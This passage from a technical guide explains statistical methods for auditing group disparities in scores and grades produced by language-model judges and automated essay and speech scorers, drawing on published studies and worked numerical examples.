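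Nobody has settled which measure is right, and *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) says that fairness in the top k has no widely accepted definition. For an audit, though, the use of the list usually determines which measure to choose. If an employer interviews the top five, B's single place among them matters more than its average exposure.

For name-swapping audits of rankings, *Counterfactual Bias Testing* proposes changing the demographic details, counting how many of the original top candidates keep their places, and applying the regulators' 80% ratio to that count. But one candidate can rise only if another falls, so if an auditor changes every name at once, a preference for one group could cancel out among candidates who all received the same change. Changing one candidate at a time and leaving the competitors unchanged is more informative.

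### How do language-model judges use their scales?

A judge that can choose from ten grades rarely uses them evenly. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models grade pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time. One response in each pair was known to be preferred. Some judges gave even the rejected responses an average grade between 7 and 8 out of 10, which left little room to grade the preferred ones higher.

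The result was many ties. On a scale of 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave both responses the same grade in about 43% of pairs, and a smaller model, InternLM2.5, did so in 69%. A 10-point scale reduced these figures to 27% and 34%. The judges were also inconsistent across repeated runs. Even the most stable ones gave a response its most frequent grade only 70% to 80% of the time.

Ties can hide a disparity. Suppose a judge gives an answer from group A a 60% probability of an 8 and a 40% probability of a 9, while the same answer from group B has a 90% probability of an 8 and a 10% probability of a 9. A developer who always takes the most likely grade would record an 8 for both. Girrbach and colleagues recommend weighting each grade by its probability,

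score = Σ n × p(n),

which gives 8.4 for A and 8.1 for B. In their tests, scores based on the model's internal probabilities matched or beat ordinary 10-point grades at picking the preferred response, by up to 5 percentage points on average. The method requires access to the model's probabilities. It also measures a disparity that users of the system may never experience, if the product always shows the most likely grade.

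Other judges underuse both ends of the scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, tested models on clock drawings, which clinicians grade from 0 to 5 to screen for cognitive impairment. The test set had about 100 drawings for each correct grade. GPT-5 was within one grade of the correct answer 92% of the time, but it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0 and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Showing it 30 graded examples raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on the best drawings, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst.

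A model that barely separates the best drawings from the next best could erase a real difference between groups at the top grade. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22% of the drawings that clinicians graded 5 and to 26% of those they graded 4. These rates are too close to say which is really higher, so a 5 from the model hardly distinguished the two grades. Suppose clinicians grade 30% of group A's drawings 5 and 20% of them 4, while they grade 10% of group B's drawings 5 and 40% of them 4. At GPT-5's rates, and if no other drawings got a 5, the model would give a 5 to 11.8% of A's drawings and 12.6% of B's. The tail ratio at the top grade (A's share divided by B's) would be 3 by the clinicians' grades and about 0.9 by the model's.

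Essay grading shows a similar loss of spread. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared several open-weight models with human raters. The best model's grades had a smaller standard deviation than the human grades on every trait. The difference was largest for grammar, where the standard deviation was 0.69 for the human grades and 0.37 for the model's when its prompt included the full marking guidelines. If two groups' mean grammar grades differed by 0.2 points in both sets of grades, Cohen's d would be 0.29 for the humans and 0.54 for the model.

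In practice the gap would probably shrink as well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that when human grades rose by one point, the judges' grades rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points on average, though noise in the human grades may explain part of this. If a judge compresses the whole scale evenly, the gap and the standard deviation shrink by the same proportion, so d stays the same. If it mainly avoids extreme grades, disparities in the tails shrink more than d does.

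These studies mostly use models that developers have since replaced. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, by asking them to rate about 500 sentences for toxicity and about 500 for sentiment. It used four rating scales and converted all the ratings to a range of 1 to 7. Changing only the scale moved a model's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. Most of the effect came from a scale of −3 to 3, probably because models treat its 0 as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the range. Without that scale, toxicity ratings typically moved by only 0.07 points.

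It is unclear whether finer scales are better. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found slightly smaller errors with scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than with the two seven-point scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed best with people on a scale of 0 to 5 and worst on a scale of 0 to 10. The tasks differ, since one study rated single sentences and the other used six broader benchmarks. In the first study, the confusing −3 to 3 scale also makes the coarse scales look worse. Neither comparison shows how the scale affects a gap between groups. If a new scale raised everybody's rating by 0.93 points, the gap would not change, but the share of each group above a fixed cut-off would. The safest choice for an audit is the scale and prompt that the deployed system uses.

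### Three ways to compare grades

In a graded version of the upper-tail case, a judge gives 10% of group A's answers a 6, 20% a 7, 40% an 8, 20% a 9 and 10% a 10. For group B, the shares are 10%, 20%, 45%, 23% and 2%.

Treating the grades as numbers gives means of 8.00 and 7.87 and a d of 0.13. This summary is sensible if the developer will average the grades, as many model leaderboards do, because the average is then what affects people. However, it assumes that the steps between grades are equal, and here it makes the disparity look unimportant.

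Comparing cumulative shares avoids the assumption:

| | 7 or more | 8 or more | 9 or more | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Group B | 90% | 70% | 25% | 2% |
| A's odds ÷ B's odds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

A scale of 1 to 10 has only nine cut-offs that can split people into two groups, so a small table can cover every possible threshold. In this respect, grades are easier to audit than continuous scores. The disparity is obvious in the last column, and it would stay the same if the developer renamed the grades or changed the distances between them.

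A third approach is to use an ordinal model, which assumes that each grade covers a range of some continuous quality, estimates the boundaries between grades, and measures how far one group is shifted relative to the other. If the judge in the shift case reported only four grades, with boundaries at 40, 50 and 60, treating the grades as 1 to 4 would give a d of 0.28, and V would be 0.27 with ties counted as half. An ordered probit model, which assumes that the underlying quality is normally distributed, would recover the true value of 0.30. With at least three grades, it can also estimate a separate spread for each group. Ordinal models are also useful when scores hit a ceiling, because they treat the top grade as "at least this good".

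Ordinal models summarize the difference between groups as a single shift, which may not describe it well. The popular proportional-odds model assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every cut-off. For the grades in the table, it would give a ratio of about 1.2, which is wrong at every cut-off and especially at 10. An auditor should calculate the cumulative shares first, and fit an ordinal model only if the ratios are roughly constant or the analysis has to adjust for other characteristics of the answers.

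### What happens to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test?

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is still easy to calculate for grades, because it is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative shares. However, the usual test is too conservative for grades. Its threshold is set for data with many different scores, where chance could produce a large gap at any of them, but with grades this can happen at only a few points.

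The problem is easiest to see with yes-or-no outputs, where the only gap is the difference in the share of yeses. With 500 people per group, the standard 5% threshold is a gap of 0.086. Chance produces a gap that large in only about 0.7% of audits if half of all outputs are yes, and almost never if a tenth are. The test therefore gives far fewer false alarms than intended, but it also misses disparities it could have detected.

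It could easily miss the disparity in the table. The largest gap there is 0.08, at a grade of 10, which is below the threshold for 500 answers per group. But in a direct comparison of the shares of 10s, the same gap would be more than five standard errors from zero.

The auditor can correct the threshold by shuffling the group labels many times, as Becker and colleagues did with credit data, and recording the largest gap each time. The shuffled data contain the same ties as the real data, so the false-alarm rate is close to 5% again. For these grades, the threshold falls to about 0.06, so the gap of 0.08 is significant.

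## How does the comparison change when groups differ in what is being scored?

In the shift case, group B's scores are three points below group A's on average. The scorer may be accurate and B's work three points weaker. Or the work may be equally good and the scorer may take three points off B. B's work could even be three points better, with the scorer taking off six. All three explanations fit the same two distributions, because

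gap in scores = gap in quality + gap in the scorer's errors,

and an auditor who has only the scores can see only the left-hand side. No statistic calculated from the scores alone can get around this, however sensitive it is to spread or tails.

An audit that swaps names avoids group differences in what is being scored by keeping the rest of each input the same. To audit the scores of real people, the auditor needs a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings or later job performance. A conditional disparity is a difference between groups that remains when the auditor compares only cases that are equal on that measure.

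Conditioning on a variable such as income can reveal a disparity as well as explain one away. In Ghassemi and colleagues' example, a lender approves men and women at the same overall rate, but at every level of income its approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for men. The overall rates match only because 60% of the women have high incomes, compared with 10% of the men.

### Should an audit compare everybody, or only equals?

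Some argue that raw gaps matter because the outcomes affect people whatever the cause. If a hiring tool turns away more Black applicants than White ones, the Black applicants lose the interviews regardless of the reason. The Golden Rule insurance company made a similar argument in a case against ETS that ended in 1984, objecting to a licensing test because fewer Black candidates passed it. American regulators' 80% ratio also compares raw pass rates.

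Most test researchers take the narrower view that only gaps between people of equal merit show bias. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, call a test fair if differences in scores come only from differences in the skills it is meant to measure. They don't expect every group to have the same score distribution, because groups have unequal access to education and money. According to *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026), the profession's official standards are broader, treating lack of measurement bias as one of four views of fairness, alongside equitable treatment, access to what the test measures, and valid interpretation and use of the scores.

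A third group of critics doubts that the measure of merit is accurate. If human raters mark group B's work three points too low, a machine that copies their scores shows no disparity conditional on those scores, while a machine that scores the work correctly appears to favour B by three points.

Raw and conditional gaps measure different things, so an audit can report both without contradiction. The doubt about merit is harder to deal with because it affects every conditional comparison.

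### A scorer that ignores language can still raise a flag

The usual check on automated test scoring compares machine and human scores within each group. Loukina and colleagues showed that this is not a conditional comparison, even though each answer has both scores.

They used 26,710 spoken answers from an English test, which human raters had scored from 1 to 4. The speakers had six first languages, with 742 people for each. The researchers then built four artificial scorers. One gave random scores. Two used the human score plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in one and 0.5 in the other. The last knew nothing about the answers and predicted the score from the speaker's home country and the country where they took the test. For each scorer and language, they converted machine and human scores to standard deviations from their overall means and averaged the difference:

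| First language | Mean human score | Random scores | Human score, noise 0.2 | Human score, noise 0.5 | Countries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.35 | −0.78 | −0.02 | −0.13 | 0.93 |
| Spanish | 2.92 | −0.20 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Arabic | 2.74 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

The scorer with noise of 0.5 had no information about language, and its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the human ones. It still exceeded the 0.1 limit for two groups, apparently underscoring German speakers and overscoring Japanese speakers. (The looser limit of 0.15 would have flagged neither.)

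The cause is that its errors were larger at the ends of the scale. A regression that predicts scores from noisy information pulls its predictions towards the middle, where most scores are. Answers that deserved a 1 came out 0.35 too high on average, those that deserved a 2 came out 0.17 too high, and those that deserved a 3 or 4 came out 0.05 and 0.29 too low. About 41% of the German speakers' answers had earned a 4 and 54% a 3, so their average error was about

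0.05 × 0.17 − 0.54 × 0.05 − 0.41 × 0.29 = −0.14,

which matches the reported −0.13 apart from rounding. The Japanese speakers, with 63% of their answers at 1 or 2, gained for the same reason.

To confirm this, the researchers took 450 answers from each group so that every group had the same distribution of human scores. The differences for the random scorer and both noisy scorers fell below 0.02, but those for the countries-only scorer remained large.

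A simple formula reproduces the results. If a scorer is a noisy copy of the human score and ignores group membership, the standardized difference for a group is

−(1 − r) × z,

where r is the correlation between machine and human scores and z is how many standard deviations the group's human mean is above everybody's. German speakers were about 0.8 above, and 0.17 × 0.8 is 0.14. With a correlation of 0.70, the usual minimum for automated scoring, a scorer that ignores groups would exceed the 0.1 limit for any group more than a third of a standard deviation from the average.

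The flag is meaningful because the German speakers' mean would drop from 3.35 to 3.16 if this scorer replaced the raters. But a developer who responded by studying how the software handles German accents would find nothing. The remedy is to make the scorer more accurate, especially for very weak and very strong answers.

### Three measures of error

Loukina and colleagues proposed three measures that separate the possibilities. Write S for the machine's score and H for the human one. Each measure is based on a regression and reports R², the share of variance that group membership explains:

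- Overall score accuracy predicts the squared error, (S − H)², from the group. A large R² means that the scorer is less accurate for some groups.
- Overall score difference predicts the error itself, S − H, from the group. A large R² means that some groups score higher or lower with the machine than with people.
- Conditional score difference predicts S − H from the human score alone, then adds the group and records how much R² rises. A large rise means that people with equal human scores get different machine scores depending on their group.

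The researchers applied the measures to the artificial scorers and to three versions of a real one, which predicts scores from features of pronunciation, fluency, grammar and vocabulary:

| Scorer | Overall accuracy | Overall difference | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 2.0% | 18.9% | not significant |
| Human score, noise 0.5 | 0.3% | 5.8% | not significant |
| Countries only | 1.1% | 0.2% | 20.7% |
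| Real scorer, all 77 features | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Real scorer, separate model for each language | 0.3% | not significant | 13.5% |
| Real scorer, 34 features | 0.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The countries-only scorer has almost no overall difference because it gives each speaker roughly the average score for their country. But it would also give a fluent speaker and a beginner from the same country the same score, and only the conditional measure shows how bad the scorer is.

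With the real scorers, reducing one difference increased the other. Training a separate model for each language removed the overall difference but more than doubled the conditional one. Dropping 43 features that differed by language among people with equal human scores halved the conditional difference, but it raised the overall difference and lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.71 to 0.67. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem that such features don't relate to the true score in the same way in every group.

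The overall difference between groups can have the opposite sign from the difference among people with equal human scores. With all 77 features, German speakers' errors were 0.11 points lower than Spanish speakers' overall, but 0.16 points higher at equal human scores. They were lower overall because so many German speakers were near the top of the scale, where the machine pulls scores down towards the middle.

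### What if the human score is wrong?

A human score can contain random error or error that favours one group. Even random error creates conditional disparities when the groups really differ in what is being scored.

Suppose that B's work in the shift case really is three points weaker on average, and that real quality accounts for 66% of the variance in human scores within each group. High quality is rarer in B, so a B member with a human score of 60 is more likely than an A member with the same score to have received a lucky rating. Among people with the same human score, A's work is therefore better by an average of 0.34 × 3, or about one point. A machine that measured quality perfectly would give A about one point more at each human score, and the auditor would wrongly report a conditional disparity against B.

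This may explain much of what Loukina and colleagues found in the real scorer. Two raters' scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.66. A rough calculation from that figure and the published means suggests that a scorer with no language bias would appear to favour German speakers over Spanish speakers by about 0.14 points and to penalise Japanese speakers by about 0.20. The observed gaps were 0.16 and 0.33, so only the gap for Japanese speakers is good evidence of a problem. Averaging several ratings of each answer would reduce these false gaps.

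Systematic error is worse because more data doesn't reduce it. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five test questions. At equal ability, the first three are equally hard for both groups, but one group has an advantage of 0.6 on the fourth and 0.8 on the fifth, in log-odds of a correct answer. If an analyst wrongly assumes that the fifth question is fair and uses it as the standard, this group appears more able by 0.8 and the other four questions appear biased against it. This explanation fits the data as well as the correct one.

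The analyst can choose between the possible explanations only by adding an assumption, for example that most of the questions are fair. Similarly, an auditor with one set of human ratings can show that the machine and the raters disagree about a group, but not which of them is right. With additional criteria, such as later grades or a second panel of raters, the auditor can check whether one measure disagrees with the rest.

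### When the disparity changes sides

Test researchers have studied conditional disparities for decades under the name differential item functioning. A test question shows it when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of giving a particular answer. The disparity is uniform if it favours the same group by the same amount, usually measured in log odds, at every ability level. It is non-uniform if it varies with ability, and crossing if the favoured group also changes.

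The spread case could be a crossing disparity. Suppose that quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The machine scores A accurately but exaggerates B's distance from the average by 20%, which gives B's scores a standard deviation of 12:

| True quality | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine score, A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Machine score, B | 26 | 38 | 50 | 62 | 74 |
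| A − B | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The scorer favours A among weak cases and B among strong ones. Write D(q) for the gap at quality q and w(q) for the share of people at that quality. There are two ways to average the gaps:

signed average = ∫ D(q) w(q) dq

unsigned average = ∫ |D(q)| w(q) dq.

The signed average is zero because the two sides cancel, while the unsigned average is 1.6 points. If the machine had scored everyone accurately and B's quality had varied more, the score distributions would have been unchanged, but both averages would have been zero.

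Many standard methods use signed averages. The Mantel-Haenszel test combines the odds ratios at all levels of ability into one, so ratios on opposite sides of 1 can cancel. The conditional measure in the speech-scoring study has the same weakness, because it estimates a single gap for each group. An auditor can correct this by adding a term for the interaction between group and quality:

S = b₀ + b₁H + b₂G + b₃(G × H),

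where G is 1 for B and 0 for A. If the auditor measures H from its average, b₂ is 0 in the spread case, but b₃ is 0.2, which reveals the disparity. Another method, crossing SIBTEST, estimates where the gap changes sides and reverses its sign beyond that point before adding up.

For yes-or-no test questions, the corresponding statistics are the signed and unsigned areas between the two groups' curves of success against ability. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, advise using only an unsigned measure for non-uniform disparities when each ability is weighted by how common it is. They also show that conventional labels for the size of a disparity, like the benchmarks for d, need care. On one common scale, a disparity is moderate when people in one group have a 50% chance of success and people of equal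 ability in the other have a 39% chance, and large when the second figure is 35%. But in simulations, one widely used measure repeatedly classified disparities as negligible when most measures rated them moderate or large.

The signed average also depends on the weights. If B's mean quality were 40, weighting by B's distribution would give a signed average of two points in A's favour, even with the same scorer. Unsigned averages, like distances between whole distributions, are small when a disparity affects few people, so plotting the gap at each quality is also worthwhile.

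Suk and Han (2024) extend these methods from test questions to algorithms in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. Their method, "differential algorithmic functioning", needs three variables: the algorithm's decision, a protected characteristic such as race, and a "fair" variable on which people should be equal before the auditor compares them. They adapt the Mantel-Haenszel test, logistic regression and a method based on prediction errors, and apply them to algorithms that decide whether pupils should repeat a school year. The auditor has to state what counts as merit by naming the "fair" variable, but can't use the method to show that the choice was right.

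These methods have rarely been used on language models. *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias* (2022) tested a speech scorer based on BERT, an early language model from Google, and found no significant differential functioning by gender or race. The result is preliminary and covers only one question.

### Comparing whole distributions among equals

Even an unsigned average of mean gaps can miss a conditional disparity. Suppose that at every level of true quality, a machine's scores average that quality in both groups, but have a standard deviation of 3 for A and 8 for B. The mean gap is zero at every level. With a cut-off of 65, however, 27% of B's members with a true quality of 60 would pass, compared with 5% of A's. Among people with a true quality of 70, 73% of B would pass, compared with 95% of A. The scores are much less reliable for B, which hurts B's strong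 candidates and helps its weak ones.

Ghassemi and colleagues detect such differences by calculating the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores at each level of a legitimate criterion, then combining the distances across levels. In this example the distance is 4.0 points at every level. The auditor has to choose how much weight each level gets, and can raise the distances to a power before averaging so that levels with larger distances count for more.

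The method needs several people from both groups at every level of the criterion. An auditor with few cases can use wider bands, but people in the same band then differ more in quality. If A's members tend to be near the top of each band and B's near the bottom, part of the conditional gap reflects that difference in quality.

### What do studies of essay scoring find?

Groups are easiest to compare when the essays being scored are identical. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored the same writing alongside descriptions of different imaginary pupils. The scores changed with the pupil's race, social class and school, and also with the order of the prompts. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses writing style rather than labels to signal the pupil's background. Style is arguably part of the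 merit of an essay but hardly of a maths answer, so the same score gap could be legitimate for essays and a bias in maths.

Other studies use real pupils and human scores. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score about 5,600 essays by American pupils on a scale of 1 to 6 and, separately, guess whether each writer was a native English speaker. Where the guess was right, language background explained 5.5% of the variance in the model's errors, and 9.3% in the conditional comparison. The errors were also 0.21 points larger on average for non-native writers. Where the guess was wrong or the model was unsure, language background explained no significant share of the variance. Gender had little effect in either case.

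We can't conclude that the model penalises writers whom it recognises as non-native, because the non-native writers it identified probably had less fluent English than those it missed. R² also has no sign, so these percentages can't show whether non-native writers gained or lost. All of the study's fairness measures average over a whole group, so they would miss a disparity that favoured one group among weak essays and the other among strong essays.

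*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) covers more of the scale. A version of Google's Gemma 3, trained on 480 graded essays, scored 12,100 others from an English test, 1,100 for each of 11 first languages. The human scores were available only as low, medium and high bands. Among essays in the same human-scored band, the model scored German speakers 0.55 standard deviations above average, French speakers 0.32 above, and Korean and Japanese speakers 0.34 below.

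Writers with European first languages scored higher than those with East Asian ones in all three bands, by 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high, on a scale of 0 to 5. The disparity therefore doesn't cross. But it affected accuracy in opposite directions:

| Model's band matches the human band | Medium band | High band | All essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| German speakers | 64% | 86% | 77% |
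| Japanese speakers | 92% | 52% | 79% |

Overall agreement is almost the same for the two groups, even though the model placed nearly half of the Japanese speakers' best essays in a lower band.

An uneven mix of training essays doesn't explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of them (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers low and Spanish speakers slightly high. Gayed leaves open whether the model is biased or the European writers' essays were better than others in the same band. If each region's human scores were roughly normally distributed, the width of the bands would account for about half of the gap in the high band, a third in the medium band and almost none in the low band. Random error in the human scores could explain some of the rest. Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) found that a version of GPT-3.5 also scored German speakers the most generously of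 four language groups, so the pattern isn't unique to Gemma.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, look directly at the top of the scale. They trained BERT to score five science questions from 0 to 2, and compared pupils still learning English with everyone else. Their measure is

(gap in the share of top scores, machine) − (gap in the share of top scores, human).

On all five questions, the machine widened the existing gap between the two groups' shares of top scores by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, an increase of 3% to 9%. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of examples, since typically fewer than 4% of English learners earn the top score. They deliberately made the shortage worse by training on 1% of the available data. The measure goes beyond mean errors, but it isn't conditional, so it combines any bias against strong English learners with other scoring errors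 that change the two groups' shares of top scores.

Adding 20 artificial answers to the training data, each a top-scoring answer written in the style of an English learner, reduced the extra gap for four of the five questions. For the fifth, the extra gap rose from 1.6 to 1.7 points.

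## How many outputs are needed to tell a disparity from noise?

Suppose a judge gives its top grade to 4.0% of one group's answers and 2.4% of another's. This gap of 1.6 percentage points may be a disparity, or it may be due to which answers the auditor happened to collect. With 500 answers per group, chance alone typically moves the gap by 1.1 points, so a gap of 1.6 could easily be noise. With 5,000 per group, chance typically moves it by only about 0.35 points, so the same gap would be strong evidence of a disparity.

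### Standard errors

These typical chance movements are standard errors. For the standardized mean difference,

SE(d) ≈ √[1/n_A + 1/n_B + d²/(2(n_A + n_B))].

The first two terms come from uncertainty about the two means, and the third, which is usually tiny, from uncertainty about the standard deviation. For the log variance ratio of normal scores, the standard error is, as before,

SE(lnVR) ≈ √[2/(n_A − 1) + 2/(n_B − 1)],

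which depends only on the sample sizes. *One dataset, four meta-analyses* compares standard deviations instead of variances. That halves both the estimate and its standard error, so the conclusion is the same. For the log tail ratio,

SE(lnTR) ≈ √[1/k_A − 1/n_A + 1/k_B − 1/n_B],

where k_A and k_B are the numbers of people beyond the cut-off, so the precision depends mostly on the few people in the tail. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance has a critical value instead,

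KS critical value ≈ 1.36 × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B),

which is the gap that two identical groups would exceed in 5% of audits.

### What can 1,000 outputs per group detect?

Dividing an estimate by its standard error gives z, and a z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 independent outputs per group, the worked cases have these expected values:

| | Shift case | Spread case | Upper-tail case |
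|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, z | 6.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Log variance ratio, z | 0 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Shares above 70, z | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance (critical value 0.061) | 0.119 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

The third row shows a test of the difference between the two shares. Dividing the log tail ratio by its standard error gives almost the same results (2.0, 3.0 and 2.9).

The test of means is by far the strongest in the shift case, and the variance test is the strongest in the spread case. In the upper-tail case, only the tail test clearly succeeds. The variance test has about an even chance of detecting that disparity, because its expected z is close to 1.96 and about half of all samples will fall below that threshold. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would miss the spread case more often than not, and the upper-tail case roughly nine times in ten. Its critical value falls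 to 0.044 only at about 1,900 people per group.

For an 80% chance of significance, the expected z has to be 2.8. Since z grows with the square root of the sample size, the number of people required per group follows from the table:

| People per group for an 80% chance | Shift case | Spread case | Upper-tail case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 175 | no number is enough | 13,000 |
| Variance ratio | no number is enough | 240 | 2,000 |
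| Shares above 70 | 1,800 | 850 | 820 |
| Scores at the 95th percentile | 780 | 790 | 550 |

The last row, for the percentile test, uses the standard error of a percentile, which is √[q(1 − q)/n] divided by the density of scores at that percentile. This test needs fewer people than the test at 70 in all three cases because more people score near the 95th percentile than above 70. It is also the only test that needs fewer than 1,000 people in every case.

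The S-index, which summarizes both tails in one number, requires much more data. In Del Giudice's simulations, detecting an S of 0.50 with 80% probability took more than about 3,000 people per group, and detecting an S of 0.25 took more than 20,000. About 1,000 per group were adequate only for values near 0.70, and smaller samples also biased the estimate noticeably towards zero. The shift case has an S of 0.43, so detecting it with S would take over 3,000 people per group, compared with 175 with d.

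Some tests that compare whole distributions are designed to better detect differences in the tails. *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (2020) combines the Wasserstein distance's measure of the area between two cumulative distribution curves with the Anderson-Darling test's extra weight on regions where gaps due to chance are small, such as the tails.

### Trying several cut-offs

The tail results assume that the auditor chose 70 before looking at the scores. If the auditor instead tries every cut-off from 30 to 70 in steps of five, and the groups are identical, each of the nine tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The tests overlap, since anyone above 70 is also above 65, but the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 30%.

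The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With nine tests, z has to reach 2.8 instead of 1.96. In the upper-tail case, the chance of detecting the disparity at 70 falls from about 87% to 63%. Raising it to 80% would take nearly 1,400 people per group, compared with 820 without the correction.

Testing several cut-offs is sometimes better than picking one. In the upper-tail case, z is 0 at a cut-off of 60 but 4.8 at 65, which is still clearly significant after the correction. Testing nine cut-offs with the correction would therefore detect a disparity that testing only 60 would miss.

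An audit of six groups has 15 pairs to compare, and testing four statistics for each pair makes 60 tests. If the groups were all alike, about three of those tests would still be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. The Bonferroni correction is severe with so many tests, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a common alternative. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the groups were alike. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × i/m, and reports every result up to that rank. On average, no more than 5% of the reported findings should then be false, provided the tests are independent or positively related.

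Checking the results while the data are still coming in also raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. Sequential methods correct for this by setting a stricter threshold at each check. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops one for auditors who can query a system only a limited number of times.

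### Why distances and ranges are positive without a disparity

Chance errors in a difference in means can be positive or negative, so they average out to zero. Distances can't be negative, and two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so the distance between them is always above zero. With 1,000 people in each of two groups drawn from the same distribution, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance averages 0.039, nearly as large as the true value of 0.044 in the spread and upper-tail cases. The Wasserstein distance averages about 0.58 points, more than the true value of 0.33 in the upper-tail case.

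The same happens when an auditor compares many groups and reports the gap between the highest and the lowest. Suppose ten groups of 50 people have identical normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10. Each group's average has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the highest and lowest of the ten averages will typically be 4.4 points apart, which is more than the real disparity in the shift case.

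Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarizing how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the range, the ratio of highest to lowest and the variance. All six overstated the variation. For the variance they could say by how much:

expected observed variance = true variance between groups + average squared standard error.

Subtracting the last term removes the error. In the example with ten groups, it is 2 squared points, and the true variance is zero.

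Bootstrapping a confidence interval doesn't solve the problem, because resampling adds a second layer of noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups for which a model was equally accurate, so the true variance between groups was zero. The ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained zero, but intervals corrected for both layers of noise contained it more than 99% of the time. On real data about Americans' incomes, the ordinary intervals excluded zero, suggesting that a model's ability to identify high earners varied by race and by age. The corrected intervals included zero, so there may have been no variation.

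### Shuffling the group labels

Only some statistics have a formula for the value expected by chance, but for any statistic one can repeatedly shuffle the group labels and recompute it, as Becker and colleagues did with credit data. The average of the shuffled values is the noise floor, and the real value is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of them.

Shuffling tests whether the two groups have the same distribution, so it suits a distance but can be the wrong test for a narrower statistic, such as the difference in means. There, it gives too many false alarms when the smaller group is more variable, as does the ordinary t-test. In the spread case, where the means are equal, the false-alarm rate is about 9% instead of 5% with 900 people from A and 100 from B.

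*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) shows how often plain shuffling can find a disparity that doesn't exist. In one simulation, a classifier missed 10% of the qualified people in both groups, but 80% of one group and 20% of the other were qualified. With 200 people per group, plain shuffling found a disparity in 12% of the runs. In another simulation, the shuffling test in FairTest, an open-source auditing tool, reported a nonexistent correlation between a model's errors and a protected attribute 75% of the time. The paper's remedy is to divide the statistic by its standard error, in the real data and in each shuffle, which lowered the two rates to 4.9% and 4.3%.

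### AgentFairBench

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) show how a noise floor can go wrong by correcting a mistake of their own. In their benchmark, language models make a yes-or-no decision about invented job applicants, borrowers and patients, and also give a score, from 0 to 100 for job applicants and from 1 to 5 for the others. Each profile comes in six versions that differ only in the name, which suggests a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

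One study measured disparity as the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores for each profile, averaged over profiles. It also submitted identical inputs repeatedly to see how much the scores varied on their own. An early draft compared the gap with the average difference between two runs of the same input. The gap was 2.4 times as large, which the draft described as substantial disparity.

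But six numbers usually spread out more than two, even if they are pure noise. For normal noise with a standard deviation of σ, the range of six draws averages 2.53σ, and the absolute difference between two averages 1.13σ. The ratio of these averages is 2.25 with no disparity at all, so nearly all of the 2.4 ratio was an artefact. With ten groups, it would be 2.73. Comparing the range of six names with the range of six noise values corrects for this.

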